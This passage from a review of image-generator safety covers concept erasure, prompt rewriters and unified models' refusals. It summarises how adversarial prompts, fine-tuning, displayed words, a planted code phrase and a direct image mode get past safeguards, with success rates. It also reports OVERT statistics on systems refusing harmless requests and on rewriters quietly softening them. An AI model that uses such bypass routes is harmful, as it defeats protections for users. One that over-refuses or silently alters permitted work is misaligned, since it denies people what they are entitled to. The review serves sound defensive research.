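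AlignGuard also includes the closest thing to refusal training for an image generator. In one variant, the preferred output for an unsafe prompt was a black picture, and in another it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it. These variants had unsafe rates of 21% and 16% on the team's own test prompts, compared with 7% when the preferred output was a matching safe picture. The black pictures also damaged image quality, with an FID of 85.4 against 71.0. So a generator can learn to answer harmful prompts with safe pictures if its training pairs the two, and it seems to learn this more easily than it learns to decline.

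Reinforcement learning needs only a score, rather than a preferred picture. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, reward the generator when a nudity detector rates the finished picture as safe. A single score at the end gives little indication of which denoising steps mattered. They therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished picture, and adjust each step according to the difference between the actual and predicted reward.

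On I2P, the model's pictures contained 40 exposed body parts, compared with 123 for ESD, 182 for UCE and 743 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a separate test on 20 kinds of object, the critic method erased the target 95.4% of the time and kept 81.6% of the others. UCE erased the target about as often (94.3%) but kept only 39.4% of the others.

### The ability to draw, or the route to it

The ESD paper claimed that its protection could not be circumvented even by a user with access to the model's weights. The design of some methods gives reason to doubt this kind of protection. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers that read the prompt and leave the layers that form bodies, skin and blood unchanged. In the two-dimensional example above, an embedding at (−1, 5) would still produce the old value for blood, (0, 1). Ordinary prompts may never produce that embedding, but the edit does not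 rule it out.

Image generators can evidently still draw nudity well after erasure with any of three methods, ESD, UCE and RECE. In figures that Vysotskyi and colleagues report, ordinary nudity prompts still worked on 20% of attempts after ESD, 22% after UCE and 13% after RECE. Adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring an erased concept back, worked on 76%, 80% and 75%. RECE was about as vulnerable to them as the other two, even though it specifically looks for embeddings the first edit missed.

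Other methods resist such prompts much better. EraseDiff, which retrains the generator, let through only 2%, and the critic method 10%. AlignGuard let through 7% to 12% across four kinds of attack, compared with 43% to 67% for the unprotected model. But resisting one set of attacks doesn't prove that the generator can no longer produce the concept. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reroute generation instead of erasing the concept. Their pictures fit either explanation, since the model tends to put another plausible object in the concept's place.

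Deep erasure can also damage the generator's overall performance. In SPQR, the benchmark by Alam and colleagues, EraseDiff scored lowest of 11 methods on both prompt following and image quality, so part of its resistance to nudity prompts may come from this general damage.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Unlike earlier tests, SPQR (Alam and colleagues, November 2025) measures whether erasure lasts after a generator is fine-tuned on harmless pictures. This matters because people routinely fine-tune open generators on their own pictures. If fine-tuning on harmless pictures brings nudity back, the model must have kept most of the ability, because the new data could hardly have taught it.

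They applied 11 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned each model in up to three ways. The lightest trained a LoRA, the next trained only the cross-attention layers, and the heaviest trained the whole generator for 10 to 20 passes through the data. The data came in sets of about 5,000 captioned pictures: everyday photographs, the same kind of photographs with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi, and specialised sets of artwork and medical scans. Robustness is

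$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}},$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning. Higher is better.

The next table covers eight of the methods. It lists these scores, for fine-tuning of the whole generator, alongside the success rates of adversarial nudity prompts on models that had not been fine-tuned. Forget-Me-Not retrains the cross-attention layers, MACE combines an edit like UCE's with a LoRA for each concept, and SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept.

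| Method | Adversarial prompts that worked | R, everyday photographs | R, non-English captions | R, art and medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 75% | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 80% | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 11% | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 2% | 0.726 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| ESD | 76% | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 75% | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21% | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
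| Forget-Me-Not | 98% | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

RECE and UCE held up best after fine-tuning on everyday photographs, but adversarial prompts defeated both at least about three-quarters of the time. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, resisted them fairly well but had nearly the worst results after harmless fine-tuning. A developer who tested only one kind of robustness could easily pick a method that fails on the other. The two problems also compound each other. When Alam and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on the Ring-A-Bell adversarial prompts, UCE scored 0.384 for robustness and ESD 0.020, though RECE still scored 0.727.

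The scores are better read as a ranking than as measurements. In the published formula, a score of 0.5 means no change. If harmfulness is a percentage, as the paper's safety score implies, Forget-Me-Not's 0.149 would mean a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, which is too small to be the "collapse" the paper describes. Some of the high scores are also impossible under the formula. SalUn produced harmful pictures for 0.2% of prompts before fine-tuning, so its score could be at most 0.55 even if that rate fell to zero, but its published score is 0.726. The scores probably come from a differently scaled version of the formula, in which case the real changes could be larger.

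Someone who checked only image quality would miss this problem and conclude that the fine-tuning had gone well. Fine-tuning the whole generator improved FID for all 11 methods and did not lower the CLIP score for any of them.

Lighter fine-tuning often did less harm, but not always. With a LoRA, ESD's score rose to 0.950, but UCE's fell to 0.819 and AdvUnlearn's to 0.087. Larger LoRAs did more damage than smaller ones for every method tested. Applying the erasure again afterwards recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not.

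### FLUX and other newer generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, which use a CLIP encoder. Reports on newer generators conflict. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) argues that methods built for Stable Diffusion do not carry over to FLUX, which adds a T5 encoder, uses flow matching and replaces the older network with a transformer. On FLUX.1 Schnell, attacks aimed at nudity still succeeded 69.6% of the time after ESD. The success rate was 59.8% with EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, and 33.4% with DVE, which corrects the picture during sampling.

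Alam and colleagues, by contrast, report that FLUX produced harmful pictures for only 5.2% of prompts after ESD and 4.5% after UCE. These results and those in *FlowErase-RL* could both be right, because Alam and colleagues' safety score measures the response to harmful prompts in general, whereas *FlowErase-RL* counts successful attacks. ESD is also weak against attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the rates on FLUX don't show that the newer design made ESD worse. Fine-tuning also had a similar effect on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.5, where ESD scored 0.682 and 0.684 respectively.

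Papers also disagree about whether ESD works on Stable Diffusion 3. Kumar and colleagues call ESD fundamentally incompatible with the model's flow-matching sampler, but Alam and colleagues ran it on the model and measured a harmful rate of 5.5%. "Fundamentally" seems too strong. A flow-matching model predicts a direction of change instead of noise, so ESD's original code would need changes, but the method's subtraction works equally well on either prediction.

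UCE may be harder to transfer. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it suits any model with linear cross-attention projections. But a generator that puts text and image through one shared transformer has no separate cross-attention, and its text vectors change from layer to layer as they mix with the image. An edit computed from the encoder's embeddings therefore fits later layers less well than the first. UCE still scores well on FLUX, which suggests the difficulty is manageable. MACE, by contrast, does not work on models that generate image tokens one at a time.

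Methods designed for the newer generators can do considerably better. *FlowErase-RL* generates a group of pictures for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For nudity, the score combines a detector's output with how well the picture matches a version of the prompt without the nudity. Some rounds of training use ordinary prompts instead, to preserve everything else. Attacks succeeded only 8.8% of the time, and FID improved slightly, from 22.0 to 21.3. The CLIP score also rose, from 31.3 to 32.6, but the reward included CLIP, so that gain is weak evidence of better quality. The balance between erasing and keeping was best on objects, where the method left the erased object in 0.8% of cases and kept other objects in 98.1%. DVE left the erased object in 3.8% of cases but kept other objects in only 19.4%.

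No comparable results seem to exist for Qwen-Image, Z-Image or any other generator with a chat-model encoder. ESD and reinforcement learning should work in principle, because neither depends on the type of encoder. Indirect prompts are the more likely weakness. A better encoder can convey a scene through description alone, so erasing the generator's response to the word "blood" might do little to stop a prompt that describes blood in other words.

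### Erasure in the encoder or in the generator

AdvUnlearn allows the most direct comparison, because its developers tried it on both the text encoder and the generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that erasure in the text encoder resisted adversarial prompts best. This makes sense if the attacker can only type prompts, since every prompt passes through the encoder.

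Erasing a concept from the generator seems to withstand fine-tuning better than erasing it from the text encoder. The heaviest fine-tuning in SPQR trained the generator and left the text encoder alone, yet AdvUnlearn still lost much of its protection. If Alam and colleagues used AdvUnlearn's standard version, which edits the encoder, that edit was still intact afterwards. The generator had probably learned to use the altered embeddings, including any traces of nudity left in them. But AdvUnlearn is only one method, and Forget-Me-Not, which edits the generator, did just as badly.

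Erasing concepts can cause collateral damage in either the text encoder or the generator. In Vysotskyi and colleagues' comparison on I2P, AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, left 28 exposed body parts, compared with 123 for ESD and 182 for UCE, which edit the generator. But AdvUnlearn's CLIP score was 28.1, compared with 30.2 for ESD, 30.9 for UCE and 31.3 for the original model. Much of that difference may reflect how strongly each method erases. At high strength, ESD also badly damaged unrelated objects.

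A clearer advantage of erasing concepts from the generator is that erasure is harder to remove than protections a user can detach. Anyone running a downloaded model can switch off Safe Latent Diffusion, unplug SafePatch or replace an edited text encoder with the original. ESD, UCE and a merged AlignGuard add-on change the generator's own weights, so undoing them requires further training or an unedited copy. Unedited copies of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 Schnell are already public, so erasure can restrict determined users only if the developer applies it before a model's first release. Even then, ordinary fine-tuning may accidentally weaken it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own servers can test for this and apply the erasure again, but someone who has downloaded the model may never notice the change.

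## Does a prompt rewriter stop harmful requests?

A prompt rewriter often removes some of the harm from a request, even when its only instruction is to describe the picture. In the most direct test so far, classifiers still flagged 43% of harmful prompts after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote them, and generators produced unsafe pictures from about a third of them. Rewriters designed for safety do better, partly because they also check the finished picture.

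Because a rewriter produces text, its safety training can take effect. Given the boxer request, it can refuse, and the user gets no picture. It can also soften the request to "a tired boxer resting on his stool", or keep the blood, perhaps in more detail than the user gave. The outcome depends on the rewriter's training, its instructions and what the surrounding software accepts as an answer. If the software has no way to handle a refusal, it might pass "I can't help with that" to the generator as something to draw.

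### From DALL-E 3 to current rewriters

OpenAI's DALL-E 3, from 2023, automatically rewrote prompts before generating images. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for refusals of harmless image requests, describes rewriting as a lightweight safeguard that commercial systems widely use. DALL-E 3 also filtered prompts with a language model and checked the finished pictures. Rewriting alone would have been a weak safeguard because users could suppress it, as Cheng and colleagues did in their tests to make sure the generator received their exact wording.

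OpenAI's more recent systems still rewrite prompts. According to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT's image system rewrites them both to improve pictures and to suppress unsafe content, and OpenAI reports that the rewriting reduces policy violations in adversarial tests.

Among open models, FLUX.2-dev and LongCat-Image include a rewriter in their standard release, and the developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo recommend one. Safety doesn't seem to be the main purpose of these tools. FLUX.2-dev's rewriter is instructed to preserve the visual content of the request, and Qwen-Image-2.0's was trained without a reward for safety. Boogu-Image-0.1 is an exception, since its rewriter also cleans up unsafe requests. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the rewriter out.

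### Rewriting direct requests

Li and colleagues tested how much harmful content a rewriter removes without being told to. They took 120 harmful prompts from each of five collections and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them. Its instructions, adapted from FLUX.2-dev's, were to preserve the objects, actions, mood and details of the request and to return only a prompt. They ran two text classifiers on the rewritten prompts and counted a prompt as unsafe if either flagged it. They then generated images from the rewritten prompts with LongCat-Image, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, and used LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet to assess the images.

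| Source of prompts | Prompts flagged before rewriting | Prompts flagged after rewriting | Unsafe images after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56K, implicit | 100% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| NSFW-56K, explicit | 100% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Lexica and 4chan | 100% | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| I2P, sexual | 100% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| I2P, violent, disturbing or illegal | 100% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| Harm in words to be displayed | 98.3% | 87.5% | 52.5% |

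For the five collections of direct requests, the average share of flagged prompts fell from 100% to 42.7%. GPT-5.4 had no instruction to make anything safer, so its safety training probably carried over to the rewriting. Some of the fall may also come from descriptive wording that was harder for the classifiers to detect as harmful.

A developer who checks only the text of rewritten prompts would overestimate how much safer the images became. In the Lexica and 4chan row, classifiers flagged 20.8% of the rewritten prompts as unsafe but 28.8% of the images, so some prompts that passed the text classifiers must have produced images that the image classifiers flagged.

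Li and colleagues also did not report unsafe image rates for the original prompts, so these five rows have no baseline. Qwen-Image drew unsafe pictures for 40.8% of the rewritten sexual prompts from I2P, close to the 38.4% that Poppi and colleagues measured on the whole of I2P without rewriting. But the 38.4% is probably not a fair baseline, because classifiers had flagged every prompt in Li and colleagues' sample, and those prompts were probably more harmful to begin with.

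### Words to be displayed in the picture

The last row of the table covers requests for pictures that contain writing, such as a sign or a caption. The generator should draw the letters without letting their meaning affect the rest of the picture, but a sign that mentions a dog may cause a dog to appear beside it.

Li and colleagues first measured this effect with 60 harmless goals, such as adding a dog or giving the picture a watercolour style. They tried each goal six times, covered up the writing in the pictures and asked a vision-language model whether the goal appeared in what remained. At least one attempt succeeded for 71.7% of the goals with LongCat-Image, 95.0% with FLUX.2-dev and 98.3% with both GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Matched pictures with different writing did not show the goals, so the scene descriptions alone could not explain the effect.

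Requests to display specific words, such as on a sign, are difficult for a rewriter because it has to copy those words exactly. When the words were harmful, GPT-5.4's rewriting lowered the share of flagged prompts by only 10.8 percentage points, compared with 57.3 points for direct requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the text classifiers also read the words to be displayed and could flag a prompt even if the rewriter had removed all the harm from the rest of it.

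The image rates are more informative. Rewriting by GPT-5.4 cut the share of these prompts that produced unsafe pictures from 74.2% to 52.5%, a drop of more than a quarter, even though the classifiers still labeled most of the rewritten prompts harmful.

The 52.5% rate for displayed words is also hard to compare with the 34.5% rate for direct requests, because the researchers had tuned the displayed-word prompts to succeed but took the direct requests from fixed collections. Untuned displayed-word prompts led to unsafe pictures 37.9% of the time after rewriting, only slightly more often than direct requests. The weakness therefore matters mainly when someone is trying to exploit it.

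The choice of rewriter made a large difference. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the same instructions as GPT-5.4, the unsafe rate was 80.4%, higher than with no rewriting. Telling Qwen3-30B to ignore the meaning of the displayed words lowered the rate to 72.5%. Switching to GPT-5.4 helped far more than adding this instruction, but the researchers didn't try an instruction to make the whole prompt safe.

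One possible reason is that rewriters copy the displayed words into their description of the scene, which happened in 77.5% of Qwen3-30B's prompts and 67.5% of GPT-5.4's. But the extra instruction cut Qwen3-30B's rate to 47.5%, well below GPT-5.4's, and its prompts still led to unsafe pictures much more often, so GPT-5.4 must have softened the prompts in some other way as well.

The absolute rates may be too low. Two people labelled 560 of the pictures, and one judged 38.2% of them harmful and the other 53.2%, while the automatic classifiers flagged 33.0%.

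A rewriter can't discard the displayed words, so part of the solution may lie in the generator. Li and colleagues found that FLUX.2-dev determines the scene before the letters become legible. They hid parts of the displayed words' embeddings for the first 20 steps, then restored them so the model could still draw the writing. This reduced the share of harmful requests that affected the rest of the picture from 97.5% to 65.0%, but made the lettering in ordinary pictures somewhat less accurate. Kumar and colleagues addressed a different problem by retraining encoders to keep offensive words from being legible at all.

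### Do rewriters make harmful requests worse?

Rewriters add detail, so they might turn a vaguely unpleasant request into a vivid one. Leng and colleagues tested whether this explained why unified multimodal models produced more unsafe pictures than diffusion models. They asked three of the unified models to rephrase the study's 30 long unsafe prompts, then scored the results with Perspective, a Google tool that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1.

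| Version of the prompts | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.368 |
| Rephrased by Bagel | 0.247 |
| Rephrased by Janus | 0.210 |
| Rephrased by Janus Pro | 0.117 |

All three models made the prompts less toxic, and Leng and colleagues concluded that amplification was an unlikely explanation. Janus Pro's results support this conclusion, since it wrote the least toxic versions but had the highest rate of unsafe pictures on the same set of prompts.

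The test is weaker evidence about rewriters in general. Many of the original prompts contain swearing, and a model could lower the toxicity score by dropping the swear words while leaving the scene just as explicit. Leng and colleagues also did not generate pictures from the rephrased prompts. They could not test the other two unified models in their study, TokenFlow and VILA-U, because those models cannot write text in their image mode.

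Qwen3-30B may have amplified harm in requests for displayed words, where unsafe pictures rose from 74.2% to 80.4% when it rewrote the prompts. The rise is fairly small, and this kind of request is unusual. Chat-trained rewriters seem more likely to soften a harmful request than to worsen it, but developers have reason to test the particular model they use.

### Three rewriters built for safety

VALOR, SPOT and iterative prompt refinement all leave the generator unchanged and try to replace an unsafe request with a safe one. They differ in how they identify the prompts that need changing.

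*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents VALOR, which first classifies the prompt. It checks the words against a list of blocked terms and the prompt's embedding against those of known unsafe phrases. It also looks for combinations of a place and an activity that are acceptable separately but offensive together, such as pole dancing in a parliament. Finally, it checks for statements of prohibition, because filters and generators can interpret the same prompt differently.

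If VALOR finds no problem, the prompt goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a language model rewrites it, following instructions for that type of problem. For sexual or violent content, the instructions are to remove the harmful parts and use neutral language or artistic metaphors instead. A classifier then checks the generated picture. If the picture is unsafe, VALOR adds a request for a respectful illustration style to the prompt and generates the picture again.

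With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 67.9% to 92.7% on I2P's sexual prompts and from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from 4chan. The concept-erasure method RECE did about as well on the sexual prompts, at 92.9%, but its CLIP score was only 21.1, against VALOR's 27.7. VALOR's score is higher than even the unprotected model's 26.7, possibly because the researchers compared the pictures with the rewritten prompts instead of the users' original ones, which would inflate the score.

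The initial classification mainly keeps harmless requests from being rewritten. In a test on culturally sensitive prompts, the full system wrongly intervened in 6.5% of the acceptable ones and missed 11.2% of the unacceptable ones. A version that rewrote every prompt missed none of the unacceptable ones, but it also altered all the acceptable ones. VALOR's performance also depends on its language model. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, it missed about a third of the risky prompts in a test of ambiguous wording.

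*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewriter that checks the picture as well as the prompt. The generator first makes a picture from the original prompt. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters then examines both, and either approves the picture or writes a new prompt. This can repeat for several rounds. A rewriter that sees only text can't check what the generator produces, so it may approve a prompt that leads to a harmful picture or change one that was already fine.

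The researchers trained the model in two stages. It first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's decisions on 3,390 prompts from I2P. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for safe pictures that still matched the original request $p_0$:

$$R(p_0,i)=\big(1-f_{\text{Q16}}(i)\big)+\beta\,\cos\big(p_0,i\big).$$

Here $f_{\text{Q16}}(i)$ is the Q16 classifier's score for how inappropriate the picture $i$ is, the cosine is the CLIP score, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Training also rewarded the model for approving a picture, which discouraged needless changes.

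Imitation of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning reduced the share of unsafe pictures about equally. On 300 test prompts from I2P, 49% of pictures were unsafe without the rewriter. The rate was 31% after three rounds with the model trained only by imitation, and 13% after reinforcement learning. A safety reward can therefore change a rewriter's behavior a great deal, so its absence from Qwen-Image-2.0's training looks like a missed opportunity. However, both the training and the evaluation used Q16, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that classifier.

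More rounds also moved the pictures away from the request. Between the first and third rounds, the unsafe rate fell from 18% to 13%, and a measure of how well pictures matched the original prompts fell from 0.233 to 0.212. After three rounds, a version with 7 billion parameters had a higher unsafe rate, 16%, but its pictures matched the prompts better, at 0.239. It had approved a picture in 89% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model, which usually kept editing until it ran out of rounds.

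SPOT, by Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, makes this trade explicit. Let $u(G^*\mid c)$ be the average unsafety, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the pictures that the original system draws for prompt $c$, and $u(G\mid c)$ the average for the protected system. Then

$$u(G\mid c)\;\ge\;u(G^*\mid c)-\mathrm{TV}\big(G(\cdot\mid c),\,G^*(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same set of pictures. If 30% of the pictures for a prompt are unsafe and the target is 5%, the distance must be at least 0.25. So no method can make a risky prompt safer without changing the pictures generated for it, but prompts that already meet the target need no change.

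SPOT therefore searches for a safe prompt that is close to the original. A language model proposes several rewrites and estimates how risky each one is. The software then picks the rewrite $c'$ with the lowest value of

$$J(c')=d(c,c')+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\;\hat u(c')-\tau\big),$$

where $d$ is the angle between the embeddings of the two prompts, $\hat u$ is the estimated risk, $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 2. A light edit with a distance of 0.2 and a risk of 0.30 scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.70. A heavier edit with a distance of 0.5 and a risk of 0.04 scores 0.50, so SPOT chooses the heavier one. The original prompt is also a candidate, and it wins with a score of zero if the model considers it safe.

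The generator draws a picture from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model checks it against the same limit. If the picture fails, the search starts again. Estimating risk from the text first means the generator has to draw far fewer pictures. In one test with a strict limit, 4.4% of pictures passed when the software didn't rank candidates by estimated risk, compared with 90% among the 1% of candidates that the language model rated safest.

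Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare SPOT with the other two designs and with POSI, an earlier rewriter that takes only text as input. The three middle columns show the share of pictures that were unsafe, each for a different set of risky prompts. The last column shows the share of 3,000 ordinary photo captions that each method left unchanged.

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | Harmless captions unchanged |
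|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 36% | 52% | – |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 25.9% |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 92.4% |
| Iterative refinement | 8% | 8% | 9% | 54.9% |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 97.7% |

SPOT did best on every measure, but its developers ran the comparison and tuned its settings on CoProV2. Iterative refinement was safer than VALOR but altered almost half of the harmless captions. Checking the picture seems to help, since POSI is the only method in the table that never does. But VALOR also checks pictures and was no safer than POSI, so how a system searches for a replacement and what it does after a failed check must also matter.

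Refusal isn't a normal outcome in any of these designs. Zhao and colleagues argue that refusals make a system less helpful, and the iterative model can only approve or revise. SPOT finds an acceptable picture for 96.4% of prompts, after 1.78 attempts on average. For the other 3.6%, it returns the last picture even though it failed the check, but a commercial product could refuse at that point.

### Harmless requests that sound risky

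Cheng and colleagues built OVERT, which tests over-refusal with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a scene of crime in a video game. Ordinary photo captions are an easier test because few mention blood, drugs or nudity. OVERT also includes 1,785 harmful prompts. The researchers tested five systems on the harmful prompts and on 1,800 of the harmless ones. DALL-E 3 appears twice because they tested it through both its API and ChatGPT.

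| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or drawn safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reaching DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT raised its refusal rate by 19 percentage points for harmful prompts and 33 points for harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect stricter filters, but the chat model may also have declined some requests itself, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

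These rates overstate how often people meet refusals in everyday use, because the test used prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. A few of the prompts also may not have been harmless. The systems still differed widely. For harmless prompts with violent themes, the category closest to the boxer, refusal rates ranged from 1.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 86.5% for FLUX1.1-Pro.

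Cheng and colleagues then tried to reduce over-refusal by rewriting prompts. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to reword harmless prompts from two categories to make refusals less likely, and people judged whether the new versions kept the original meaning.

| Category | Meaning kept | Refused by Imagen 3 | Refused by DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | Refused by FLUX1.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
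| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Refusals fell in every case, and two of the systems almost stopped refusing prompts about illegal activities. But rewriting changed the meaning of more than half of the prompts in that category. Gemini generally kept the meaning when it added context, such as saying that a picture was for teaching, but often changed it when it replaced sensitive words with vaguer ones.

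Softening a prompt can therefore be a hidden form of over-refusal. A sports magazine that asked for the boxer with a bleeding nose might receive an image of a boxer with a clean face, without any explanation, and a benchmark that counted only refusals would record this as a success.

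## When one model both writes and draws, do its text refusals cover its images?

Text refusals only partly cover the images a unified multimodal model draws. The model can decline to draw something if the software lets it write a reply first and it recognises the request as one it learned to refuse. If either condition fails, it may draw the picture anyway. In the largest benchmark of such models, GPT-5 produced unsafe output for 26.4% of requests for images and 6.2% of requests for text.

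Mostly the same weights produce a unified model's words and pictures, so there were good reasons to hope that its text refusals would also cover its images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded natively in GPT-4o, its chat model at the time. A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard listing the advantages of using one network for text, pixels and sound, including a "unified post-training stack". Developers teach refusals during post-training, so a shared process could in principle cover every kind of output. However, the whiteboard is only a hint about how OpenAI trains its models.

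### How a picture can begin without a written decision

Janus-Pro, an open unified model with 7 billion parameters, generates images by predicting image tokens. It first produces a token that marks the start of an image, then 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid.

In a chat, the model has a choice. It can answer the boxer request with a sentence that declines, or it can write a few words of agreement and then the marker. Call the request $x$, the marker $m$ and the image tokens $v_1$ to $v_{576}$. Once the marker is in place, the probability of a particular picture is

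$$P(v \mid x, m) = \prod_{i=1}^{576} P(v_i \mid x, m, v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}).$$

Refusal training lowers the probability that the marker appears after a harmful request. It doesn't have to change the probabilities in the formula, which determine what the picture looks like.

Janus-Pro's standard image mode inserts the marker automatically, so the model has no chance to decline first. If it would decline a request in 89 of 100 chats, those chats would produce 11 pictures, while 100 attempts in image mode would produce 100. The model also can't decline partway through, because all 576 remaining tokens are pieces of a picture.

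Some unified models can't answer an image request with a text refusal. Harmon, a smaller open model, always outputs an image when asked to generate one, and TokenFlow and VILA-U cannot write text in their image mode. An internal refusal signal might still be active while such a model draws, but as with a text encoder, it would make the picture milder only if training had taught the model to respond to it that way.

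### Teaching Janus-Pro to refuse pictures of feet

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested how refusal training in text affects a model's drawing. They had already found that unified models can draw things they cannot describe. When ChatGPT-5 drew nine well-known film posters from memory, it got about 6% of the checked details wrong, compared with 45% when it described the same posters in writing. The researchers also trained Janus-Pro and Harmon on 600 portraits of invented people, each with a name. When given a name, the models drew the right face, but their answers to written questions about the person's hair or eyes were barely better than guesses.

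If what a model learns from pictures doesn't carry over to its writing, refusals it learns in text might not cover everything it can draw. To test this, the researchers imagined a company that wants its model never to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for dangerous content.

They trained Janus-Pro in two stages, changing only its language network. The first stage taught the model to associate 50 photographs of feet with "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten search results. The phrase stood in for a code word that the company doesn't know about.

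The second stage taught refusal. For 110 requests that mentioned feet, some of them misspelled, the correct reply was a fixed sentence declining to generate harmful content. For 110 ordinary requests, it was a sentence of agreement and then the image marker. With $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the correct reply, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

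The paper describes these replies as containing words and the marker but no image tokens. So the second stage taught the model when to start a picture but gave it no examples of what a picture should or shouldn't show.

The researchers then sent the model two plainly worded requests for feet and two that used the rare phrase, 512 times each. They repeated the experiment with three training runs. On average, the models refused 89% of the plain requests and 24% of those with the rare phrase. They never refused a harmless request.

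The 24% average describes none of the three models well. Two never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused it roughly 70% of the time. All three refused it less often than the plain word. A company that had never heard of the phrase could not have tested it, so it could not have known whether its model usually refused the phrase or never did.

Refusal training also did not reduce the models' ability to draw feet. When the researchers switched to the standard image mode, which skips the written reply, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the pictures, the models still drew clearly recognisable feet. They scored 0.732 on GenEval, which tests how well pictures match prompts, compared with 0.738 for the original Janus-Pro, a difference well within the margin of error.

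The result about drawing ability is the more convincing of the two. It follows from how the training worked, and it probably applies to any model that learns to refuse only in text. The company in the example could still protect its users by always making the model reply in text first, as long as it kept the model on its own servers, since someone who downloaded the model could use the image mode directly.

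The result about the rare phrase is harder to interpret. The researchers planted the phrase themselves and taught refusal with only 110 requests, all using more familiar words. A model that only writes might also fail to apply its refusals to an unfamiliar synonym. Aerni and colleagues report no matching test in text, such as asking the trained model what the phrase means or to write about the subject, so they haven't shown that the gap comes from the difference between text and images. A commercial model with far broader refusal training might recognise more unusual wordings, though it would probably have learned more of them from its training pictures too.

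### The UniSAFE benchmark

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared image and text output from 15 models on a benchmark of 6,802 test cases, testing each model only on the tasks it supported. Four of the seven tasks produce an image: drawing from text, editing an image, combining two images, and editing over several turns. The other three produce text. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) judged every output, and the unsafe rate is the average of their verdicts. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the judges' average risk ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human annotators.

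The table covers the 12 models that can both draw from a written request and answer one in text.

| Model | Unsafe images | Unsafe text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% | 20.2 |
| UniPic2.0 | 65.3% | 47.9% | 17.4 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6% | 47.7% | 13.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% | 13.8 |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 45.1% | 12.7 |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% | 12.3 |
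| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% | 11.7 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 11.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 49.8% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% | 7.6 |
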